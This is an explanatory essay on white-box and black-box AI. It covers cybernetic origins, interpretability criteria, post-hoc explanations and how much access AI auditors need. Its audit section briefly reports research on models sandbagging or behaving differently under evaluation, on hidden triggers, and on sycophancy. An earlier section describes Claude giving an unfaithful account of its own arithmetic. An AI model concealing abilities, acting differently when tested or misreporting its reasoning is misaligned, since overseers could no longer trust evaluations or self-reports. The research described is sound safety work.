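# White-box and black-box AI models, and four barriers to symbolic AI

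## Symbolic AI, neural networks and the meaning of "white box"

In artificial intelligence, a white-box model can be understood or inspected, while a black-box model is opaque. Writers on AI usually put symbolic AI at the white-box end of the scale and neural networks at the black-box end. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules or logic to symbols that stand for concepts. A neural network computes with many numerical weights learned from data. Symbolic methods dominated the field's early decades, but today's most successful systems, including chatbots, use neural networks.

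*Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) argues that four barriers have kept symbolic AI from wide use: mathematics that hides how the parts of a system interact, the imprecise meanings of ordinary words, the lack of a general ontology (an explicit specification of concepts and the relations between them), and combinatorial explosion (the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger). Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "white box" means, and the term has at least three meanings.

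### One loan, decided by rules and by weights

An AI model, at its simplest, is a procedure that takes an input and returns an output. Suppose a lender wants a model that takes a few facts about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". A symbolic version could consist of three written rules:

1. If the yearly repayments exceed 30% of the applicant's yearly income, the loan is unaffordable.
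2. If the loan is unaffordable, or the applicant has missed a debt payment in the last two years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose an applicant earns £40,000 a year, has missed no payments, has held her job for four years and wants a loan with repayments of £10,000 a year. The repayments would take 25% of her income, so the loan is affordable, and because she has missed no payments, the answer is "approve". If the repayments were £14,000 a year, they would take 35% of her income, so the loan would count as unaffordable and the answer would be "refuse". A clerk could write out the reasoning for either answer in a letter to her.

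Each term in these rules stands for something the lender and the applicant both understand. Kalmykov and Kalmykov treat this as the central feature of symbolic AI. The program derives "unaffordable", which does not appear on the application form, from one rule and uses it in another. Expert systems, which made symbolic AI prominent in the 1960s and 1970s, chained many such rules together.

A neural network for the same job contains no rules about loans. Let $b$ be the repayments as a share of income, $m$ the number of missed payments in the last two years, and $t$ the time in the current job, in decades. A very small network, with weights invented here for illustration, might compute:

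$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 3.0b + 1.2m - 0.5t)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; -0.8b + 0.4m + 1.5t)$$

$$s = 0.6 - 1.6h_1 + 1.1h_2$$

The lender approves if the score $s$ is above zero. The network's hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are intermediate results that feed the final sum. Taking the maximum with zero turns any negative value into zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the two stages would reduce to a single weighted sum. For the applicant above, $b = 0.25$, $m = 0$ and $t = 0.4$, which gives $h_1 = 0.55$, $h_2 = 0.40$ and $s = 0.16$, so the lender approves. With one missed payment, the score drops to −1.32 and the lender refuses.

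The lender supplies the records of past loans and the shape of the network, but a training program sets the weights, including the 1.2 and the −0.5. The program starts from arbitrary weights, computes scores for the past loans, and compares those scores with what the borrowers did. It then shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats the process many times.

The two models agree so far, but they disagree if the applicant has one missed payment and twenty years in her job instead of four. The rules still refuse her the loan, while the network gives her a score of 2.6 and approves it, although no one wrote an exception for long service. The network also has no fixed limit on repayments. Its three equations imply that, for applicants with no missed payments, the limit is about 28% of income after four years in a job and about 54% after ten. The lender can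 change the limit in the rules by editing one number, but the network's limit depends on several weights, and changing any of them also changes other decisions.

It is also hard to say what $h_2$ stands for. It rises with time in the job, which sounds like "stability", but it also rises with missed payments, and lenders have no word for that combination. This hardly matters in a network with nine numbers, because anyone can work out by hand what it will do. Nobody could do that for the networks behind chatbots, which have billions of weights.

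### Wiener's boxes and Ashby's problem

The vocabulary of boxes is older than this contrast and comes from electrical engineering. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* traces how cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, took the black box over from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), the founding text of the field, defines both boxes in a footnote to the new preface of its second edition (1961). A black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input voltage, although we may have no information about the structure that does it. A white box is a similar apparatus in which the builder has built in the relation between input and output according to a definite structural plan. Wiener called the terms "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined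 usage".

Kalmykov and Kalmykov credit both terms to the 1948 edition, which is probably wrong. The index of the second edition lists "white box" on only two pages, one in the 1961 preface and one in a chapter Wiener added that year, and has no entry for "black box". An index can miss a passing use, so this isn't proof. Kalmykov and Kalmykov also describe Wiener's boxes as types of mathematical model, but his footnote is about pieces of apparatus. This difference matters more than the date, because what Wiener did with his white boxes looks surprisingly like machine learning.

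His problem was to imitate an unknown circuit. The experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a bank of white boxes whose design is known. Noise makes a good test signal because, given long enough, its fluctuations will come close to any curve one might care to try. Call the output of the black box $y$ and the outputs of the white boxes $w_1, w_2, \dots$ Wiener picks white boxes for which the average product of two different outputs is zero and the average square of each output is one. If a weighted sum of the white boxes can reproduce the black box, so that $y = c_1w_1 + c_2w_2 + \dots$, then multiplying both sides by $w_k$ and averaging over time makes every term on the right vanish except one:

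$$c_k = \overline{y\,w_k}$$

The bar stands for the average, so an instrument that multiplies two voltages and averages the result can measure each weight in turn. A finite number of white boxes usually can't match the black box exactly, but these weights give the smallest mean square error. Wiener adds that feedback circuits can set the weights automatically, making the bank of white boxes a working equivalent of the black box.

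Wiener states explicitly that the white box copies only the black box's behaviour, and that the internal structure of the two "may be vastly different". So an engineer can own a white box that does everything the black box does, know all of its wiring, and still have learned nothing about how the original works. Adjusting weights until the outputs match is also closer to training the loan network than to writing the loan rules. Wiener described it as a kind of learning.

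In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes an engineer who is given a sealed box with input and output terminals. The engineer may apply any voltage or shock he likes to the inputs and watch the outputs, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby mentions a literal case, in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. He thought the situation was very common. A psychologist studying a rat in a maze faces the same problem, as does a child working out how to use a door handle.

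The investigator works from what Ashby calls a protocol, a dated list of input and output states. In his worked example, the input has two settings, α and β, the output has four states, f, g, h and j, and the protocol has 17 entries. The investigator sorts the entries by what followed each combination of input and output. With the input at α, f always led to f, g to j, h to j, and j to f. With the input at β, f led to h, h to h, and j to f. Since no combination led to two different results, he can conclude that the box has behaved like a determinate machine, and he can use the table of these transitions to predict its next output state.

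One cell of the table is empty because the box was never in state g while the input was at β, so an investigator cannot tell from the record what would happen then. Ashby concludes more generally that everything an investigator can know about a black box, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, is a re-coding of the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". Study from outside therefore has two limits. The record does not cover cases that no one has tried, and even a complete record would not identify a single mechanism, since very different structures can behave alike, as Wiener pointed out.

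The investigator may also find that the same input and state sometimes lead to different results. Ashby offers two options. The investigator can look for a variable missing from the record, as a chemist might find that an erratic reaction becomes predictable once he allows for traces of chloride. Or he can give up on predicting single steps and look for regularities in the averages.

### Three criteria that can disagree

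Writers now use three separate criteria to call a model white-box or black-box. Under the mechanism criterion, a model is white-box if it derives a system's behaviour from known parts and their interactions, and black-box if it only fits inputs to outputs. Under the comprehension criterion, a model is white-box to the degree that a person can follow how it reaches its outputs. Under the access criterion, a system is white-box to an examiner who may inspect and run its internals, and black-box to one who may only send inputs and read outputs. "Grey-box" describes anything in between under any of these criteria.

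These often don't go together. Suppose the lender replaces its rules with a points formula that starts at 50, subtracts 20 for each missed payment and 1 for each percentage point of income that goes on repayments, adds 2 for each year in the job, and approves anyone who scores 30 or above. The applicant from before scores 50 − 25 + 8 = 33 and gets her loan. Anyone who can do simple arithmetic can follow this formula, but the lender keeps it secret, so the applicant is in the position of Ashby's engineer, sending in applications and reading the replies. If two people with identical forms get different answers, she can only guess at a variable she has not been told about.

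A large language model whose weights anyone can download is the reverse case. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and an examiner with enough hardware can run it, read every number in it, and change any of them to see what happens. But the examiner cannot see why the model produced one word and not another just by reading the numbers, whereas anyone reading the points formula can see at a glance why an applicant failed. How well a person can understand a system with more effort is a matter of degree. So is access, since an owner can open some parts of a system and withhold others.

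| Model | Mechanism | Comprehension | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three loan rules, published | Black | White | White |
| Secret points formula, as an applicant meets it | Black | White, for anyone who sees it | Black |
| Language model with downloadable weights | Black | Mostly black | White |
| Published simulation of every household and employer in a town | White | Grey | White |

Simple written rules are the standard example of a white box, but those in the first row don't meet the mechanism criterion because they don't describe how a borrower comes to default. The 30% limit is a rule of thumb, and a lender could have arrived at it by searching old files for the figure that best separated good loans from bad. A model that met the criterion would have to represent wages, bills and savings month by month and derive the point at which the money runs out. Such a model could cover a whole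 town, with employers laying off workers who then stop spending at other employers. Every part and interaction would be known, but the route to any single default might run through millions of steps, which is the reason for the grey in the last row.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov use more than one of these senses. They apply the mechanism criterion when they class mechanistic models of complex systems as white boxes and phenomenological ones, which describe behaviour without deriving it from parts, as black boxes. They apply the comprehension criterion when they call neural networks black boxes because humans cannot logically trace how the decisions come about. They also call symbolic AI "a completely transparent white box" without saying which sense they mean. The three loan rules are symbolic AI by any definition, and a clerk can follow them in a minute, but they contain no mechanism of default.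 Showing that a symbolic system is easy to follow therefore does not show that it represents the causes correctly.

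## How far a person can follow a model

The comprehension criterion is easy to apply to three loan rules, but harder to apply to three thousand, or to a short formula whose inputs mean nothing to anyone. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He proposed three properties that could make a model transparent, and a model can have one without another.

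### Lipton's three properties

Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective and that people's ideas of it could differ by several orders of magnitude.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which is easy to understand. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic is.

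Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. He points out that we can prove that training a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, will settle on a single solution, even for data we have not seen yet. In 2016 he wrote that nobody could guarantee this for deep neural networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons researchers did not understand.

*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) keeps this last meaning and counts the lack of a unique solution against deep models. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead defines algorithmic transparency as a user's ability to understand the procedure by which the model produces its output. Its example is nearest neighbours, which finds the stored case most similar to the new one and copies its label. This definition is hard to use for sorting models, because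 a neural network also produces its output by a definite procedure, as the loan network's equations show.

There is also some disagreement about whether each property implies the weaker ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The loan network looks like a counterexample, at least under Lipton's definitions, because a person can work through it by hand even though $h_2$ has no clear meaning.

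No standard test exists for simulatability or decomposability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about what the formula does when one variable changes within an interval. An earlier study asked people to estimate the output of a linear model and recorded how far off they were. These scores depend on who is answering, which is probably appropriate.

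The table places seven common families of model against the three properties, using Lipton's meaning for the last one.

| Model family | Can a person work through it? | Do the parts have meanings? | Do we understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | With tens of inputs | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes |
| Decision tree | One decision, nearly always; the whole tree, only if small | Yes, if the inputs do | Partly |
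| Rule list | Only if short | Yes, but each rule depends on those above it | Depends on the method |
| Additive model | With tens of inputs | Yes, one curve per input | Depends on the method |
| Nearest neighbours | Only with few stored cases | Yes, if "similar" has a clear meaning | Yes, it only stores the data |
| Tree ensemble | No | Each test does, the combined vote doesn't | Partly |
| Neural network | Only a toy one | Usually not | Mostly not |

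A rule list works through its rules in order and stops at the first one that applies, so the fifth rule covers only cases that the first four did not match. An additive model has a separate curve for each input. To score an applicant, a person reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value for that input and adds the heights. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. The usual method for training a single tree picks one split at a time. This method is easy to understand, but it does not guarantee that the tree is the best or the smallest.

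*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) gives each model family one main property: decomposability for linear and additive models, simulatability for decision trees, and algorithmic transparency for nearest neighbours. Trees qualify as simulatable only because the study capped their depth at six, which allows at most 64 final outcomes.

### Size against family

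A decision tree applies one yes-or-no test at each level, so the number of possible outcomes, or leaves, can double every time the tree gets a level deeper. A tree of depth 20 can have

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

leaves. Any one decision takes at most 20 tests, and a lender could list all of them in a letter. Reading the whole tree at one leaf a minute would take two years without sleep. An applicant can therefore get a complete account of her own refusal from a model that no person has ever read through. Lipton noticed this gap and suggested splitting simulatability in two, with one version for the size of the model and another for the work behind a single prediction.

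In a linear model with 10 inputs, a prediction takes ten multiplications and a sum, and a person can look over all the weights at once. With 10,000 inputs, at ten seconds per multiplication, a single prediction takes about 28 hours. The person usually has to use every weight, but can skip those whose inputs are zero. A spam filter might have a weight for each of 10,000 words, but an e-mail that contains 80 of them needs only 80 additions.

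A single decision is far easier to check in a tree with a million leaves than in a linear model with 10,000 inputs, although both types of model are usually ranked as readable. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth 20 needs up to 10,000 tests and then a vote, so its decisions are about as hard to check as those of the large linear model.

Size also makes it harder to tell what each weight means. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Without those inputs, vaccination partly stands in for frailty. An analyst can think through what each of ten inputs might stand in for, but I doubt anyone could do it for ten thousand.

 

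A small model can be just as hard to make sense of. The blog post *Interpretability in ML* describes a decision tree of depth three that classifies images of digits from 784 raw pixel values. It gets 50% of them right, even though its eight leaves cannot cover all ten digits. Anyone could work through the tree in seconds, but it isn't clear why the pixels it tests should separate one digit from another. A tree of the same size that used readable features, such as the number of corners, did worse.

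Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This applies to symbolic AI. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, observe that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can be too much for a person to take in. They add that people can understand a rule and still miss its effects. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. Kalmykov and Kalmykov's description of symbolic AI as completely transparent therefore fits a small rule set much better than a large one.

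### Secrecy, skill and complexity

People also fail to follow models for reasons other than size. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three sources of opacity, each needing a different remedy: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. If the lender published its secret points formula, any applicant could check her score, though many would need someone to explain the formula if it were published only as program code. Neither step would help much with a large language model, even one with downloadable weights.

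Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a shorter list, in which a black box is either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary one. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that its documentation suggests COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complex. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if each entry had an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of completed forms would contain at least one. Because the calculation is secret, a defendant will struggle to show that an error changed the score.

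Some owners want to explain their decisions without giving the model away. American law entitles people to a specific reason when a lender refuses them credit, but a competitor could send in many invented applications, collect the reasons, and reconstruct the model. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose a way round this for models made of rules. Suppose an applicant meets all the conditions of some refusal rule $r$. The lender gives her a list of conditions $e$, all true of her, and the list counts as faithful if it contains the whole rule:

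$$r \subseteq e$$

If the real rule is "income below 5,000", the lender may tell a 20-year-old that it refused her because her income is below 5,000 and she is 20 or younger. The explanation is true, since the model refuses everyone who fits it, but it hides the fact that the model also refuses older people with the same income. The method picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's data as possible, within a limit on its length. Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three strategies for copying a model and report that it protects the model well.

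They use "transparent" to mean that outsiders can see or copy the model, whereas Lipton uses it to mean that a person can understand the model. In their example, the model is a white box to the lender's staff under the comprehension criterion and close to a black box to applicants under the access criterion. A 20-year-old applicant who reads that explanation could reasonably, but wrongly, expect her chances to improve on her next birthday. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that would not tell her that her age made no difference.

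### Explanations added afterwards

Zhong and colleagues start from a model that is already readable. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it, usually because nobody can read the model itself. Lipton describes one popular method, which fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs near a single case. Another, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that most influence how a network classifies an image.

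Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user usually cannot tell which ones. Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same information. In Rudin's data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation could predict a model's outputs from race when the model itself uses only age and criminal history. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built a linear model of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Saliency maps leave too much out. Rudin shows a photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical.

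The small loan network shows both what a local explanation can do and how it can mislead. For the applicant with four years in her job, both hidden units are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing and the three equations collapse into one:

$$s = 0.6 - 5.68b - 1.48m + 2.45t$$

This explanation is exactly right for her and for anyone similar. Each missed payment lowers the score by 1.48 points. A second applicant has 32 years in her job and repayments at 10% of her income. Her $h_1$ is zero with or without one missed payment, so only $h_2$ contributes to her score, and $h_2$ rises with missed payments. Her score is 5.79 with a clean record and 6.23 with one missed payment, so the first applicant's explanation has the wrong sign for her.

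*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues more generally that most available methods give at best locally reliable but globally misleading explanations. Unlike Rudin, it recommends interactive methods that help people contest decisions, because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Rudin's wording is also stronger than her argument, which shows only that a simpler explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere. The equation above is simpler than the network, yet it has no error for the first applicant. The applicant needs a reliable statement of where the explanation stops being true, which most post-hoc methods don't supply.

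Lipton had already pointed out that people explain themselves in much the same way. Human brains have none of his three forms of transparency, and people may explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it. He still thought post-hoc explanations could be useful, but warned that designers might end up optimising them to sound plausible. He compared this to admissions officers who cite "leadership" when their decisions reflect racial or gender bias.

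Doboszewski and Elder study the methods that turn sparse radio-telescope data into images of black holes. They argue that astronomers can trust an opaque machine-learning method if other methods provide independent checks on its results, and they see little need for interpretable models where such checks exist. This seems right for black-hole imaging, but independent checks can be hard to get elsewhere. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has no such check on its refusals.

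### The price in accuracy

Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and past convictions. She reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, she found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team improved the predictions by more than that when being able to read the results led them to correct the data. She also criticises a well-known diagram of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because its axes have no units and its curve is not based on data.

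Rystrøm and colleagues, on the other hand, call the trade-off "a technical inevitability". Both sides have a point. Let $F$ be a set of flexible models, $S$ the readable ones among them, and $L(f)$ the error of a model $f$ on a fixed set of data. Then

$$\min_{f \in F} L(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in S} L(f)$$

because any readable model is also available to someone who searches the larger set. Restricting the search can never lower the smallest error on those data. But the two sides may be equal, or nearly so, and the inequality says nothing about new data, where a flexible model may do worse because it has fitted noise. Rystrøm and colleagues are right about the direction of the constraint, and how much accuracy it costs is a matter for experiment.

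In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published an experiment on readable models. They started with a public collection of 450 data sets and removed synthetic and unsuitable ones, which left 137 regression problems, where the model predicts a quantity, and 79 classification problems with two classes. They compared nine methods on the regression problems and seven on the classification problems. For each data set they repeated the test four times, each time using half of the data for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final score. In total they did more than 700,000 training runs.

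For regression, the methods fell into a fairly clear order. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that can include some interactions between pairs of inputs, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was in the next group with an additive neural network and a linear model extended with squares and products of the inputs. Single trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models ranked lower. In the direct comparison of scores, the difference between explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. For classification, explainable boosting machines led slightly and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the others overlapped so much that no stable order emerged.

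These results cannot settle the argument between Rudin and Rystrøm, because Billa and colleagues tested no black-box model. They also declined to compare interpretability across families, since nobody has a common unit for it. What they can show is the cost of simplicity within a family, which turns out to vary:

- Among linear models, adding squares and products improved accuracy but produced many more terms to read.
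- Among trees, a method that searches for the best small tree produced far fewer nodes than ordinary training and predicted almost as well. It took about a hundred times longer to train.
- Symbolic regression lost ground to other methods as data sets grew, while its formulas stayed short. Tripling the time limit on ten large data sets made almost no difference, so Billa and colleagues blame the penalty on complexity.

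The small trees support Rudin's view, since their main drawback was computing time rather than lost accuracy. Symbolic regression is closer to the trade-off that Rystrøm and colleagues describe, although the evidence about the loss of accuracy is indirect.

All of this concerns tables with meaningful columns. Images, sound and raw text don't come in that form. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there too. Lipton describes linear models of medical time series that approached the accuracy of neural networks only after heavy processing of the inputs, after which they were no longer decomposable. The readable digit features, by contrast, kept their meaning but lost accuracy.

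### Neural networks on the same scale

Neural networks do not all have the same place on the scale, because restricting a network's form before training can make it more readable. The additive network in the comparison by Billa and colleagues computes a separate curve for each input, starting with straight lines and bending them only where a straight line does not fit the data. People can read these curves like those of any other additive model. The network finished in the second group for regression, although it was the slowest method to train apart from symbolic regression, which ran to its time limit by design.

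Nobody has built a competitive chatbot this way. Even a small language model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications to produce each piece of a word, which would take a person about 317 years at ten seconds per multiplication. Simulatability is impossible at this scale, so researchers who study these networks aim for something like decomposability. They look for parts that have meanings and check how those parts interact.

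Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Individual units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with units that tend to match recognisable concepts. They then traced which units influenced which others on a given prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found units for Texas active at an intermediate step before the answer, Austin. To test whether these units affected the answer, they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Such an intervention is better evidence than a saliency map because it changes the supposed cause and shows whether the output changes as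 predicted.

The same work includes an example of an unfaithful explanation. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. Inside the model, they found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. Rystrøm and colleagues warn public bodies that a language model's account of its own decision can sound authoritative without reflecting the decision's basis.

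Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of what was going on in the model. This was one method in early 2025, and other methods may do better. The successful cases are evidence against any flat claim that the black box remains closed. In the Dallas and Austin example, researchers traced a good part of the route, which Kalmykov and Kalmykov say humans cannot do, and confirmed it by experiment. But a person who needs to know why a model gave a particular answer cannot count on the method to explain it, and Kalmykov and Kalmykov are still right about the model as a whole.

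## What an examiner is allowed to inspect

Lindsey and colleagues could trace how Claude got from Dallas to Austin partly because they worked for the company that owned the model. An outside examiner has only the access the owner permits, which may be limited to typing questions and reading the answers. People who study audits disagree about how much more access a safety examiner needs.

### Five forms of access

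Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish five forms of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, including black-box, white-box and grey-box access. With black-box access, an examiner can only query the system. With white-box access, she can use the whole system, including its weights, its activations (the values its hidden units take for a given input) and its gradients (how much the output would shift if an input or weight changed slightly). She can also fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access is anything between the two.

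The form of grey-box access closest to white-box is de facto white-box access, in which the examiner can run any analysis on the model's internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. It is separate from the other four, since an examiner could have the training records without the model, or vice versa.

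| Access | What the examiner can see | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Does the system fail on the cases she tried? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | How close did the system come to a different answer? |
| De facto white-box | The results of any analysis of the internals | Mostly the same as white-box, if the interface is flexible enough |
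| White-box | All the internals, before and after further training | Does the model represent a certain concept? Has it lost a dangerous ability or only stopped showing it? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Where did a fault come from? What did the developer know about it? |

Seeing the score as well as the decision can tell an examiner much more about the loan network. Suppose she wants to know how it treats people like the first applicant, with four years in the job and no missed payments. If each query returns only "approve" or "refuse", she can find the repayment limit to within a tenth of a percentage point in ten queries, by repeatedly halving the range. If each query also returns the score, four queries give her the whole equation for applicants of this kind. She needs one query for the original applicant and one for a change to each of the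 three inputs.

Neither set of queries would reveal that the network raises the scores of some people with long service when they miss payments. An examiner who has the nine weights can work this out on paper. For someone with repayments at 10% of income and a clean record, a first missed payment starts to raise the score after about 24 and a half years in the job. An examiner who can only query the network will find this if she thinks to test such people.

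A score can count as an output or as inside information, depending on the system. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra audits medical models, some of which contain a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra cannot see the medical models' weights, but each query returns log-odds, a continuous score. This is still black-box access, but the auditor gets far more information from each answer than a loan applicant would get from a yes or no.

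### Why queries might not be enough

Casper and colleagues' argument against audits that rely on queries alone runs roughly as follows:

1. A modern AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the examiner has to guess which ones matter.
2. Her guesses will tend to miss failures that ordinary-looking tests don't set off, such as those that depend on a hidden trigger.
3. The results depend on the inputs she picks. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's behaviour on those cases and leave the fault in place.
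4. She cannot test the parts separately. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, she doesn't know what the model behind it would have done.
5. Queries reveal little about the cause of a failure. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may not remove the underlying problem.
6. Access to the internals and to the development records helps with all of these difficulties, so a rigorous audit needs more than queries.

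The first step is Ashby's empty cell on a much larger scale, and it is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the last step, and the evidence for that step varies.

The case for white-box access is strongest for images. An examiner with gradients can calculate which small changes to the pixels would push the system towards a mistake, while an examiner without them has to search for those changes. Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive against language models. They think white-box methods are still useful there because they find different kinds of failure.

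Their example of what internals could add concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An examiner worried that the model gives conservatives and liberals different answers could collect conversations for years without proving that it doesn't. But if she trains a classifier on the model's activations and the classifier cannot predict whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model seems to lack the information it would need to pander in this way. This would be better evidence than many harmless transcripts, though not proof, since the classifier may be bad.

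Developers train models not to display harmful abilities, but researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring those abilities back. An examiner who is allowed to fine-tune the model can check for this directly.

Outside-the-box access is easier to justify. Researchers who examined widely used training sets found hateful material and child-abuse imagery that earlier checks had missed. Internal test results also help an examiner avoid repeating tests the developer has already run. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should always state what access they had, because nobody can interpret a clean result without knowing what the auditor was able to inspect.

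### Why queries come first

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes four things an auditor might receive: the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" of the model without its weights, and the trained model itself. Any of the first three is compatible with many finished models, which can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor needs the trained model to see how a particular system behaves.

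One example is Facebook's formula for ranking posts, which around 2017 counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it, but could not have worked out from the formula alone what people's feeds would look like.

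Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access to the trained model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. Black-box tests have practical advantages, because the auditor can run them before release and on situations that have not yet come up. She can also use the same test on systems with quite different internals, without the developer having to reveal how they work.

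They also contrast AI with human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices if an auditor asked them to assess invented applicants. The results of a black-box AI audit, they write, are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same version that the public will use and the system treats a test like any other input. The second condition is no longer safe to assume. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite evidence that leading models can behave differently under evaluation. They study sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, much as the recruiters might hide their prejudices.

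Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption plays the part of a legal presumption. A simple case shows what queries can establish. Suppose the auditor draws $n$ test cases at random from those the system will really face, and it passes all of them. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is just under 5%. Three thousand clean tests are therefore reasonable evidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand cases. The auditor would need about three million clean tests for equally good evidence that it fails less than once in a million. Running that many is easy with a loan model. But random sampling, however easy, is close to useless for finding a failure that only one unusual kind of input triggers, or that someone is deliberately trying to provoke.

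The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur themselves say it is not enough in every context. It cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and American law often considers intent. The two sides still disagree about how much more access to add. Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, since nobody can tailor an audit to every system. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

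Lawmakers have often left open what an examiner may inspect. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The rules specify which ratios the auditor must calculate, but not how the auditor gets access to the tool.

### What deeper access costs

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so a leak could expose the developer's trade secrets and, if the model is dangerous to misuse, harm the public. Withholding the weights does not entirely solve this, because an examiner may be able to reconstruct the weights from certain other internal values. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable secret.

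Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. An examiner could develop her tests on a mock model, then submit them for the developer to run on the real one. She could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could bind her, as they already bind financial auditors who see confidential accounts. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers, so employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors. These points seem to answer the objection about secrecy fairly well for a small number of vetted examiners, but they help less if dozens of organisations want access.

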